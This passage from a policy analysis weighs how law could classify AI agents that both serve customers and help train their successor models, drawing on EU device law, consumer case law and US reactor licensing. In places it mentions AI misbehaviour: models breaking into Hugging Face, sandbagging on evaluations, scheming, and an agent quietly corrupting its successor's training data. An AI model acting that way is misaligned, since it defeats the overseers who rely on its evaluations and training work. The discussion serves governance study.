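EU medical-device law has a similar safeguard. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), a device that contains a medicine follows the device rules if the medicine's action is ancillary. If the medicine's action is the principal one, medicines law governs the whole product, but the device part must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements.

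A primary-purpose test would be much riskier if one of the two categories carried no duties. If AI law exempted every system used mainly for research, an agent that used 51% of its compute for research would also be exempt for the other 49%, including its repairs to software that customers were using.

### Any business purpose that is more than negligible

Johann Gruber, an Austrian farmer, bought tiles from the German company Bay Wa to re-roof his farm building. He thought their colours varied too much and sued in Austria. He could do that only if he had bought the tiles as a consumer, since a business buyer would normally have to sue Bay Wa in Germany. Slightly more than 60% of the building's floor area was his family's home. The rest included a machine room, fodder silos and space for over 200 pigs.

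The parties agreed on the floor plan, but the Austrian courts used different criteria to classify the purchase and disagreed about the answer. The first court looked for the predominant purpose, found that the seller could not have known which one predominated, and treated Gruber as a consumer. The appeal court considered a farm building to be business premises by nature and thought that an order for 24,000 tiles also suggested a business purpose.

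In *Johann Gruber v Bay Wa AG* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice held that a buyer with mixed purposes can't use the special rules for consumers, even if the private purpose predominates, unless the business purpose is "so limited as to be negligible" in the context of the whole purchase. The Court left the Austrian courts to apply this test, but a farm that took up nearly 40% of Gruber's building would be hard to call negligible.

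The consumer rules protect a weaker and less experienced party, and the judges reasoned that a person who buys for a business does not need that protection, even if the purchase also serves the home. The rules are also an exception to the general principle that defendants are sued in their home courts, and judges interpret exceptions narrowly.

If research is the exception in AI law, the example agent would not be exempt under this reasoning, because customer service takes 60% of its compute, which is far from negligible. It would probably not be exempt even if that share were 20%. The AI Act's "sole purpose" rule is stricter, since its wording has no allowance for a negligible second purpose.

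But the *Gruber* test works only if the law already treats one purpose as the rule and the other as the exception. If development and operation each carry ordinary duties, neither is an exception. Both of the agent's purposes are more than negligible, so the test would not help choose between them.

Under the judgment, the person who claims the special status has to prove that the business use is negligible. An AI company would also bear the burden of proof, which makes sense because it holds the records and outsiders can't see the system. However, if the objective evidence doesn't establish a significant business purpose, the court should in principle treat the buyer as a consumer. Legislators who borrow the test should leave that part out, because it would let a company benefit from keeping poor records on an internal agent.

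A buyer can also lose consumer status by making the seller think the purchase is for business, for example by using business stationery. EAPIL's *CJEU Rules on “Implied Waiver” of Consumer Status under Brussels I bis* (2023) describes a later ruling in which the Court applied this rule again. By the same logic, a company that told investors its agent ran customer service could not later tell a regulator that the agent was only an experiment.

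The EU has other rules for mixed contracts besides *Gruber*. The Consumer Rights Directive treats a buyer as a consumer if the business purpose is not predominant, and in June 2023 the Court took the same approach to unfair contract terms. A buyer with a 60% private purpose could therefore be a consumer when challenging an unfair term but not, under *Gruber*, when choosing where to sue. The result depends on each law's purpose, which is a reason to doubt that one test could classify the example agent for every AI duty.

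### A fixed share of cost or income

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses percentages to separate research reactors from commercial ones. Its rule has changed twice since 2018, as the NRC's *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facilities* (2026) explains.

Until January 2019, a nuclear facility needed a commercial licence if more than 50% of its annual costs went on producing materials, products or energy for sale, or on selling services other than research, education or training. Congress then changed the test from spending to income. According to the NRC's *Background for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff’s … Public Meeting* (2019), the statute had not previously limited how research facilities recovered money from commercial work. Under the new test, a research reactor could recover up to 75% of its annual costs through sales, with no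 more than 50% from sales of energy. Sales of research and education did not count.

In July 2024, Congress returned to a test based on a reactor's spending but kept the higher percentages. A reactor can now hold a research licence if no more than 75% of its annual costs are devoted to commercial sales, and no more than 50% to sales of energy. The NRC amended its regulations to match in April 2026.

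A reactor might cost $10 million a year to run, with $6 million of that going toward making medical isotopes that sell for $8 million.

| Test | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019: more than 50% of cost | $6 million of $10 million is 60% | Commercial |
| 2019 to 2024: more than 75% of cost recovered through sales | $8 million of $10 million is 80% | Commercial |
| Since July 2024: more than 75% of cost | $6 million of $10 million is 60% | Research |

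If the isotopes had sold for $5 million, the reactor would have counted as a research facility under the 2019 test, with the same fuel, staff and hazards. If it had spent the $6 million on generating electricity for sale, it would be commercial today, because the limit for energy is 50%. The eCFR's *Class 103 licenses; for commercial and industrial facilities* (2026) also keeps the 50% limit for "production facilities", which broadly means plants that make plutonium or reprocess fuel. A production facility that spent 60% of its budget on commercial work would therefore need a commercial licence, while the isotope reactor would not.

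The example agent's classification varies just as much. If its costs are proportional to its compute, it is commercial under a 50% limit and research under a 75% limit. Under an income test, its classification would depend on the company's prices. If the agent cost $50 million a year and customers paid $45 million for the services it maintains, the company would recover 90% of the cost and the agent would be commercial. If the company offered the same services free to attract users, it would recover nothing and the agent would be a research system.

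None of these percentages measures danger. A reactor doesn't become more hazardous when its commercial share rises from 74% to 76%, and the agent's ability to damage a training run doesn't depend on what customers pay.

The nuclear rule draws a somewhat arbitrary line between research and commercial facilities, but this does little harm because both need a licence. A commercial licence adds review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, mandatory hearings and a fixed term of at most 40 years, but the NRC already knows that a research reactor exists and where it is. The financial stakes are also small, as the NRC estimated that the 2026 rule would save the 32 existing research licensees and the agency only about $44,000 in total. The same kind of line would matter far more in AI regulation if systems below it had no duties at all.

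### Both sets of rules at once

The simplest rule is to apply the requirements for both purposes rather than choose between them. Under Article 1(3) of the EU's medical-device law, devices with both a medical and a non-medical purpose must meet the requirements for each "cumulatively". A laser that treats a skin disease and removes tattoos has to satisfy both sets, even if its owner uses it mostly for tattoos.

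Operational duties would then apply to the example agent's customer repairs, and development duties to its work on the successor. The 60/40 split would be irrelevant, as it would be under any existing AI rule that applies to two activities at once.

Medical-device law also has a method for handling overlapping rules. A device that is also machinery must meet the machinery requirements where a relevant hazard exists and those requirements are more specific than the device rules. A motorised hospital bed, for instance, could have to follow a detailed machinery rule about crushed fingers as well as a general duty to be safe. AI legislators could use the same method if a general duty to monitor the agent overlapped with a detailed duty about training jobs.

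Companies could object that cumulative duties mean two sets of paperwork for one system. This is fair where both sets of duties require the same risk assessment, and a legislator could let one document satisfy both. But combining duties also doesn't create new ones, and the AI Act requires little of an ordinary internal agent as a system.

### Things in use before approval

Some laws have a separate status for products that people use before regulators approve them. In the United States, a company can give an unapproved drug to patients in a trial after filing an investigational application with the FDA, unless the agency stops the trial. The company may not promote the drug as safe or effective. An experimental aircraft can fly under a special certificate for purposes such as research, but it generally may not carry passengers or cargo for pay.

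EU medical device law has a category, the "investigational device", for devices that are used while they are still being developed. The law excludes these devices from its definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service". A patient may therefore live with an implanted investigational device for years even though, legally, it was never put into service. The device is still regulated, because the same law has rules for clinical investigations.

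This is the most attractive precedent for a dual-role system, but it fits the example agent badly. An investigational device is, by definition, one being assessed in an investigation. During most of its research, the example agent writes code and grades answers for another model, which makes it more like laboratory staff than a test subject.

Investigational status also restricts ordinary commercial use, which takes up 60% of the agent's compute. An experimental aircraft that spent most of its time carrying paying passengers would violate its conditions. The status is also usually a step toward approval, as it is for a drug in trials. The agent's developer has no approval to seek, so the agent could remain investigational indefinitely.

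The precedent is a much better fit for the agent's first weeks, when three engineers are trying it out. A legislator could allow such a trial under a written plan, with a limit on users and a date on which the company must either stop or accept the full duties. The AI Act's closest equivalent is its rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but the example agent isn't high-risk.

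### How relabelling changes the answer

Suppose the company starts saving the agent's customer repairs as practice problems for the successor. Because those repairs now produce training data, the company records a quarter of its customer-service compute as research. The recorded share for customer service falls from 60% to 45%, and the share for research rises from 40% to 55%, although the agent is still doing the same repairs for the same customers.

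The company could instead run two copies, one for customers and one for research. The table shows the result under each rule, assuming that costs are proportional to compute and that research is the exempt category under the *Gruber* test.

| Rule | 60% customer service, 40% research | After relabelling: 45% and 55% | After splitting the agent in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| More important purpose, measured by compute | Customer service | Research | One of each |
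| Any business purpose that is more than negligible | Not exempt | Not exempt | Research copy exempt |
| Commercial if over 50% of cost | Commercial | Research | One of each |
| Commercial if over 75% of cost | Research | Research | One of each |
| Both sets of rules | Both apply | Both apply | One set for each copy |
| Separate status for trials | Customer work exceeds a trial | Still exceeds a trial | Research copy qualifies only if it is itself under test |

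The company has described the repairs truthfully, since they serve both purposes. But a percentage test requires it to assign each unit of compute to one side, and nothing in the technology determines which. The total is also debatable. Suppose the training jobs that the agent starts use as much compute as the agent itself. If the company counts them as research, research rises from 40 units in 100 to 140 in 200, or 70%. The nuclear rule's exception for sales of research could also change the result. If a third of the agent's customer service supported customers who were buying research services, the commercial share would fall from 60% to 40%.

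The *Gruber* test and the cumulative rule are much harder to evade by relabelling, because small changes in the figures rarely affect the result. A company could still evade them by splitting an agent into commercial and research versions, since it can copy an agent in minutes, whereas a reactor is expensive to divide. The split would have at least some practical effect if the research copy lost access to customer software, and an authority might still assess linked copies together.

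Regulators can also check a label against what a product does. Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device?* (2026) describes a July 2026 Court of Justice ruling on hospital identification wristbands. According to Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?*, the Court held that the analysis covers both the manufacturer's intended purpose and whether the product objectively performs a medical function. The manufacturer's stated purpose alone therefore doesn't make a product a medical device.

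### Whether anyone has proposed a hybrid status

None of the AI laws and bills discussed so far creates a named hybrid status for systems that operate and develop at the same time. The two papers that address the subject most directly don't include a draft of one either.

Kwon and Casper come closest to describing a legal category for systems with two purposes. They write of AI systems that "serve dual purposes as both operational tools and development platforms", but they use the phrase to explain why the existing categories fail. They suggest basing duties on a system's functions or on mechanical limits such as cumulative compute, without adding a new category. They use "hybrid approach" only for the mix of reporting rules in California and New York.

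Stix and colleagues include experimental aircraft, novel drugs and novel medical devices among the industries they compare with AI. They focus mostly on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which they consider closer to AI in how fast and how irreversibly harm can spread. Their recommendations are for AI companies and include tests for scheming (a system covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend), tiered access for staff and internal oversight bodies. They don't recommend an investigational or experimental status for AI systems. The comparisons with stents, roof tiles and reactors are also only analogies, since the people who wrote those rules were not thinking about AI.

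A hybrid status would also need its own boundaries. Suppose a law called a system "hybrid" if it spent at least 10% of its compute on each purpose. The example agent, which splits its compute 60% and 40%, would qualify. But a company could avoid the status by keeping research at 9% of an agent's compute, and that agent could still write the program that trains its successor. Regulators would also have to enforce two boundaries instead of one, the first between operational and hybrid systems and the second between hybrid and research systems.

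## Duties triggered by what a system does or can do

A legislator worried about what an agent could do to its successor could write a duty that is triggered by the agent's access to training runs, regardless of how the agent divides its time.

Kwon and Casper suggest that a duty would begin when a system meets any of three functional criteria: the organisation relies on it for consequential work, it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or it runs with reduced safeguards. None of these depends on whether the system is finished or who outside the company can use it. A developer could no longer avoid the duty by calling the agent a research project, though somebody would still have to establish whether it met one of the criteria.

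### What would show each mark

The simplest test of reliance is to see what happens when the system is switched off. According to one employee, OpenAI's work slowed when the company withdrew the internal model that had posted its results on GitHub. An inspector could also count how many of a system's changes go live without a person reading them, or ask whether staff could take over its work. The work must also be consequential, because a whole company may use a chatbot to find meeting rooms without much depending on the answers.

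Access is better documented, because a company has to issue credentials before an agent can use a protected computer. Kwon and Casper's examples of such access include launching training runs, reading private codebases and changing experimental code. But a list of permissions shows only what the company meant to allow. The models that broke into Hugging Face had no permission to be there, and an agent without access to the training cluster can write code that an engineer later runs on it.

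Reduced safeguards are harder to prove. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, designed to comply with any request. An inspector could send the same harmful requests to the internal and public versions and compare how often each refuses. But some employees can rewrite an internal system's standing instructions or connect new tools, so its safeguards may differ between sessions. If the company has never released a version, the inspector has no obvious point of comparison, and a developer that never added any safeguards could claim that it hadn't reduced them.

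The example agent acquires the marks at different times. It gains access to sensitive infrastructure in February, when it receives permission to start training jobs. The company clearly relies on it by June, when the successor is learning from answers the agent has graded. If the company also removed a filter against writing attack code in January because its security team found the filter a nuisance, the agent would have had reduced safeguards from the start.

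The same test can make a small laboratory's experiment look worse than it is. For example, four university researchers might want to know whether a monitor can catch a deceptive model. They take a small, freely available model, remove its training to refuse harmful requests, and run it for two weeks on a computer with no network connection. Nobody relies on the model and it can't reach other systems, but the experiment requires them to reduce its safeguards.

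Kwon and Casper's test requires only one of the marks, so it could cover this laboratory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a similar test, but a system must meet all of its conditions. The system must be highly relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and by subterfuge. Anthropic expects the test to apply first to systems used extensively inside AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors.

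Anthropic's version excludes the laboratory, but it could also exclude the example agent in February, when the agent can start training jobs but has only three users. Requiring any two of Kwon and Casper's marks would work better. The agent would qualify in February because it has access to training runs and lacks a filter, while the laboratory would have only one mark. However, an agent with the same access and a full set of safeguards would not qualify until people relied on it, so a legislator might prefer to make access to training runs sufficient by itself.

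### A limit on inference compute

Kwon and Casper's mechanical alternative needs much less judgement. A law could set a threshold for a system's cumulative inference compute, the total number of operations it uses to produce answers, and require the developer to comply with the full duties before the system passes it.

Suppose that a company runs 30,000 agents at once, each producing 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and that each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per token for each of the parameters it uses, so this would suit a model that uses 100 billion of them. The total is:

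- 30,000 × 50 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second;
- 3 × 10¹⁷ × 86,400 seconds = about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day.

With a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the company would have to comply within about 39 days.

The same limit would apply to 30,000 copies of the model that only translated product reviews, with no tools and no access to anything important. They would also reach it in 39 days. In February, when the example agent can already start training jobs, its three engineers might run ten copies between them. Together, ten copies use about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a day and would take about 317 years to reach the limit. If one copy started a huge training run, the run's compute would count as training, not inference.

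Even if the limit were lowered to 10²² operations, the translators would pass it in just over nine hours, while the ten agents would still take more than three years to reach it.

A running total also depends on what the law counts. If the count restarted with each weekly update, the 30,000 agents would use about 1.8 × 10²³ operations per version and never reach 10²⁴, so the law would have to add up all versions and copies. Counting the AI systems that monitor the agents would discourage monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If monitoring added 20% to the total, the company would reach the limit in 32 days instead of 39, and it could delay that by up to a week by monitoring less.

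Reinforcement learning causes a more awkward problem because every training attempt involves running the model, which is technically inference even though its purpose is training. If the law exempts these runs, a company can describe some of its agents' daily work as training attempts, and the regulator must again determine what the activity is for.

Inference compute has some connection with risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a model can gain ability during use by reasoning for longer or making repeated attempts. A capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer compensates this way. Ansari finds that the main existing thresholds, including the AI Act's 10²⁵, count only training compute. The EU's Code of Practice is a partial exception because an increase in inference compute can prompt a new evaluation, but it has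 no fixed running total of such compute. A total also would not show whether the compute went to a thousand attempts at one very hard problem or to a thousand easy questions.

Another advantage, according to Kwon and Casper, is that the limit would cap the security exposure before a company complied. This is true of harm that grows with use, such as an agent's mistakes, but much less true of theft, because someone can steal the weights of an idle model.

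### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Duties can also begin when tests show that a system has a particular ability. Kwon and Casper mention sophisticated deception, autonomous operation beyond set bounds, and advanced knowledge of biology or chemistry. Leading AI companies have written capability thresholds into their own safety frameworks, and three of them, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have one for AI research automation. Anthropic's current policy dates from July 2026, and Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* from April 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and by August 2026 the company was rewriting it, as Constantin reported.

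| Framework | Threshold for AI research automation | What crossing it means for internal use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | *High:* the model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024. *Critical:* fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | *High:* tighter security and protections for heavy research use. *Critical:* sufficient safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release | Company leaders, advised by an internal group |
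| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of AI | Planned logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments and published risk reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | *Acceleration:* use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. *Automation:* the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | A safety case before "high-risk" internal deployment, and stronger protection for the weights | An internal governance body |

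Anthropic's second test requires a year to bring as much progress as two years would have brought before. If models normally improved ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, they would have to improve 81-fold. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is close to a doubling, although the two measures are not the same. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement but admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

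Anthropic would not have to stop using a model that crossed its threshold. The first version of its policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has committed to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead. Some duties start earlier. Within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of automated research or serious misalignment than the models it has already publicly analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis of that model. For its regular risk reports, such models include at least any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

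Google DeepMind's acceleration level depends on what has already happened, so its protections may arrive after the speed-up they are meant to manage. The automation level depends on what a model can do, which Google could test before relying on it. Both levels still depend on the boundary between development and deployment, because high-risk internal deployment needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, but "further development" does not. If Google ran the example agent, someone would have to decide whether writing part of a training program was use of the agent or further development of its successor. The framework's one fixed point for a full capability assessment is before a new model's first *external* deployment. Google assesses models at other times too, but a model that never leaves the company would never reach that point.

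OpenAI distinguishes two levels of danger, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches Critical must have them during development as well. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), a High rating should also trigger protections against unpredictable or deceptive behaviour when OpenAI's own staff use the model heavily for research.

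OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a process in which a model moves from research to internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work, and then to external deployment. The company reviews the model's safety before each move and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. The first review would come before the example agent repairs live software, which is when its developer most needs a check. But OpenAI's researchers also use models in closed environments during the research stage, so the company must still decide when that use has become practical work.

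The example agent would probably not cross the highest threshold in any of the three frameworks. It writes training code and grades answers, but the company still employs researchers who direct the work. The agent comes closer to OpenAI's High level, which an agent that does a good engineer's work for everyone might reach. Anthropic's separate test for access and reliance suits the example agent better than Anthropic's research threshold does, because an agent can damage its successor long before it can replace the people who build it.

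### Who judges that a model has crossed

All three companies judge their own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and company leaders decide, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group determined that neither o3 nor o4-mini, both released in April 2025, reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update to that framework, finds it improved but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

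Outsiders have already disputed one such judgement. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI still treated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. One expert told Fortune that if the incident did not reach Critical, the company needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the evidence about Astra as separate from the breach, so the announcement doesn't prove the critics right about the earlier judgement. It shows that a company will sometimes report against its own commercial interest, but nobody outside OpenAI had the power to make it reach either conclusion.

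Anthropic promises an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. But Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that none has, the mandatory review never happens. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review, and METR has examined Anthropic's evidence without waiting for a model to pass the threshold.

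A capability test can also be wrong when everyone is honest. Kwon and Casper warn that companies may train models to pass evaluations. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists sandbagging among the risks for which OpenAI was still developing tests. For research automation, Google may also consider how much its models speed up its own work, since it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into such research. This evidence is harder for a model to fake, but Google holds almost all of it.

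### Aiming well or measuring easily

Kwon and Casper see a trade-off between functional triggers, which aim at the right thing but rely on reports that regulators can't easily verify, and mechanical thresholds, which regulators can verify but which may cover too much or too little. The calculation above supports their point about coverage, since the same limit applied to translators after 39 days and to a dangerous agent after 317 years.

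Their claim about verification is weaker for internal systems. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. But these are ready only if the deployer cooperates, since an uncooperative one could lie about which model it was running. Inside an AI company the developer is also the deployer, so the company itself measures the operations count.

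Computing hardware provides a partial check. If each chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 30,000 agents need about 1,000 chips. If the company rented those chips, the cloud provider would have its own records. But a company with 100,000 chips of its own could describe the 1% that runs the agents as part of a training run, and an inspector who saw only the electricity bill could not disprove this.

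A mechanical limit is still useful as a filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) justifies training thresholds as an easy but imperfect way to find systems that deserve more attention. An inference limit could do the same if exceeding it required only a short notice to the regulator. The translators' employer would spend an afternoon on the form, and the regulator would learn that a large internal system existed. If exceeding the limit triggered the full set of duties, companies flagged by mistake would face a much heavier burden.

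The small dangerous system needs a different trigger, and access is the most practical functional mark because it requires the least interpretation. A law could start the duty when a company first lets an AI system launch training runs or change live software. The company's credential records would show the day in February when the example agent got this access, so nobody would have to decide how much reliance was enough. An agent that broke into the training cluster would leave no such record, so the law would also have to cover unauthorized access.

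## Duties placed on the developer and its research activity

Legislators can avoid testing each AI system for access or reliance by regulating the company that runs it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this for the largest AI developers. A law would apply to a company based on a characteristic such as its spending on AI research, and the duties would extend to all its risky activities. Nobody would have to decide whether the example agent's midday programming was development or use, or on which day the three engineers' trial became deployment.

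### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. US law mostly regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it ships. Many banks have duties as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. An AI developer is more like a bank in this respect. The danger posed by the example agent in March depends on who approves its permissions, how well the company protects its weights and which other systems the agent works with.

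Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from the features of any model. A company might guard an algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Other dangers come from combining models. A company might have a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. Assessing the two separately could miss the danger of using them together.

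Automating AI research also makes it harder to base the law on training compute. Suppose a model above the compute limit discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a successor below the limit. Legislators would have to decide whether to regulate the successor like its predecessor, and whether it would matter if human researchers had contributed half the idea. The successor's compute would be irrelevant if the law applied to the company instead.

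Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against making dangerous capabilities the trigger, because companies would then have a reason not to look for them. A trigger based on spending avoids this problem.

In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly recommends selecting developers instead of individual models for review, because today's systems get their capabilities from a combination of models, surrounding software and compute.

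### How to choose the companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A new company could therefore have duties before its first large training run.

This makes part of the classification problem an accounting question. Suppose the example agent's developer spends $1.2 billion a year on AI and records a quarter of it as customer service. Its research spending is then $900 million, which is below the threshold, so the law doesn't apply. But a company that spent $5 billion would have to relabel at least 80% of it to avoid the law. Labels matter only for developers near the spending threshold, whereas under a purpose test they can matter for any system with mixed uses.

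A company could also try to evade the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, so such an attempt would be fairly obvious.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an August blueprint for federal law, combines two conditions: a developer must have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, and must have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The spending condition would cover much smaller companies, but the first condition still requires counting compute, which is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixed design a sensible intermediate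 step.

### Small firms, harmless work and general rules

A company's size is a good guide to danger only if capable systems are expensive to build. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this held while progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs. Regulators could track companies' chips and energy use to see which ones were scaling up. Size becomes a less reliable guide if progress comes from cheaper methods. A firm that spent $60 million adapting a freely available model for expert-level hacking would fall below both spending thresholds.

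Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They reply that the leading companies would still create distinctive risks. That justifies regulating those companies but leaves small firms unaddressed. A separate duty triggered by a system's access to training runs or live software could apply to small firms regardless of how much they spent.

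A high threshold protects harmless work outside the large companies. The four university researchers who study a deceptive model on an isolated computer would have no duties. A safety team that ran the same experiment inside a large developer would have to follow that company's procedures. Making a log entry would be a small burden, but needing a separate licence for each experiment could stop the work.

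Duties on a company can also be too general to constrain it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the content of the duties open. Their options include disclosure, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. A company told only to "manage risk" could write a policy that lets its agent start training jobs without review.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises, or found ways around them, in the past two years. Under the group's blueprint, a regulator would set minimum standards and could not lower the level of safety they provide. Examiners would check whether a company followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, and only the government could decide the second question. Regulating the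 company this way would make the duties binding and settle who has them, but the standards would still have to deal with particular models, tests and safeguards to establish what makes an agent safe.

### Disclosure of how AI builds AI

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models. The group's August blueprint had already described a detailed scheme, modelled on the quarterly and event-based reports that US companies file with the securities regulator. Each developer would have to report every quarter on how far it had automated its AI research, and report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

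The reports would rely mainly on figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work in each category of research and the share of AI output that a person has examined. Companies would also report whether human oversight was meaningful. Meaningful oversight depends on whether people can and do intervene before others use the output, whether they have the time and information to check it properly, and whether review procedures keep them in control.

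Suppose the example agent grades 4,000 answers in an afternoon and an engineer reads 40 of them. The company would report a review rate of 1%. If the regulator's rules treated permission to start training jobs as a material change, the government would learn of the February decision within days, whereas a quarterly summary might arrive months later. The company would still have to sort the agent's work into categories, and the afternoon's grading could fit more than one. Choosing the wrong category would make a reported figure inaccurate, but the law would still apply to the company.

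The reports would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. It could therefore automate all its research and satisfy the reporting duty by disclosing that it had, although the report might lead to an examination or tighter standards.

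The scheme is only a proposal. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September, US senators were pursuing a separate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to independent evaluators at the time, and Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the government to make this voluntary commitment enforceable. Amodei proposed legislation in a second essay on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the legislation would put independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access".

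An evaluator with that access could read the example agent's logs and question the developer's engineers. The evaluator might notice the February permission the same week, without waiting for a quarterly report or an annual audit. But access doesn't include the power to stop anything, so under a voluntary arrangement the company can hear the evaluator's objection and continue anyway.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays them. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, evaluators under Anthropic's draft bill would work under the Commerce Department, but AI companies might pay their salaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes to partly address this problem for private verifiers by passing their fees through a fund run by the regulator and limiting how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one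 developer.

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one of a few specified causes. An evaluator who found the example agent slowly corrupting its successor's training data could report this, but the government would probably have no grounds to act.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, also gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) describes the accord that AI companies signed in September as voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

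### Conditions on building the next model

Amodei's November essay also proposes mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, and a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from doing research on future models for 14 days, though the model may do safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

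The rule restricts one activity and allows the system to do other work. During the waiting period, the example agent could repair customer software but could not write its successor's training program.

If each model has to help build the next, the wait limits how many generations a company can build in a year. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a company takes 180 days to build a successor, a 90-day wait lengthens each generation to 270 days. If automation later cuts the building time to 10 days, each generation still takes 100 days. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the agents work, while a 14-day wait allows at most about 26.

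The limit depends on what counts as a new model. If every weekly update counted, the company could use only versions at least 14 days old for research, or about 13 updates old under a 90-day rule. If updates never counted, the agent could become 43% better at difficult tasks in twelve weeks, as in the earlier example, without triggering a wait. Someone must also decide whether the exception for safety work covers the afternoon grading, which both checks the agent and trains the successor.

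Another possible condition is that the developer must present a safety case before a training run can continue past a fixed point. For the example agent's successor, the safety case might rest on evidence that the company's monitors catch attempts to tamper with training data.

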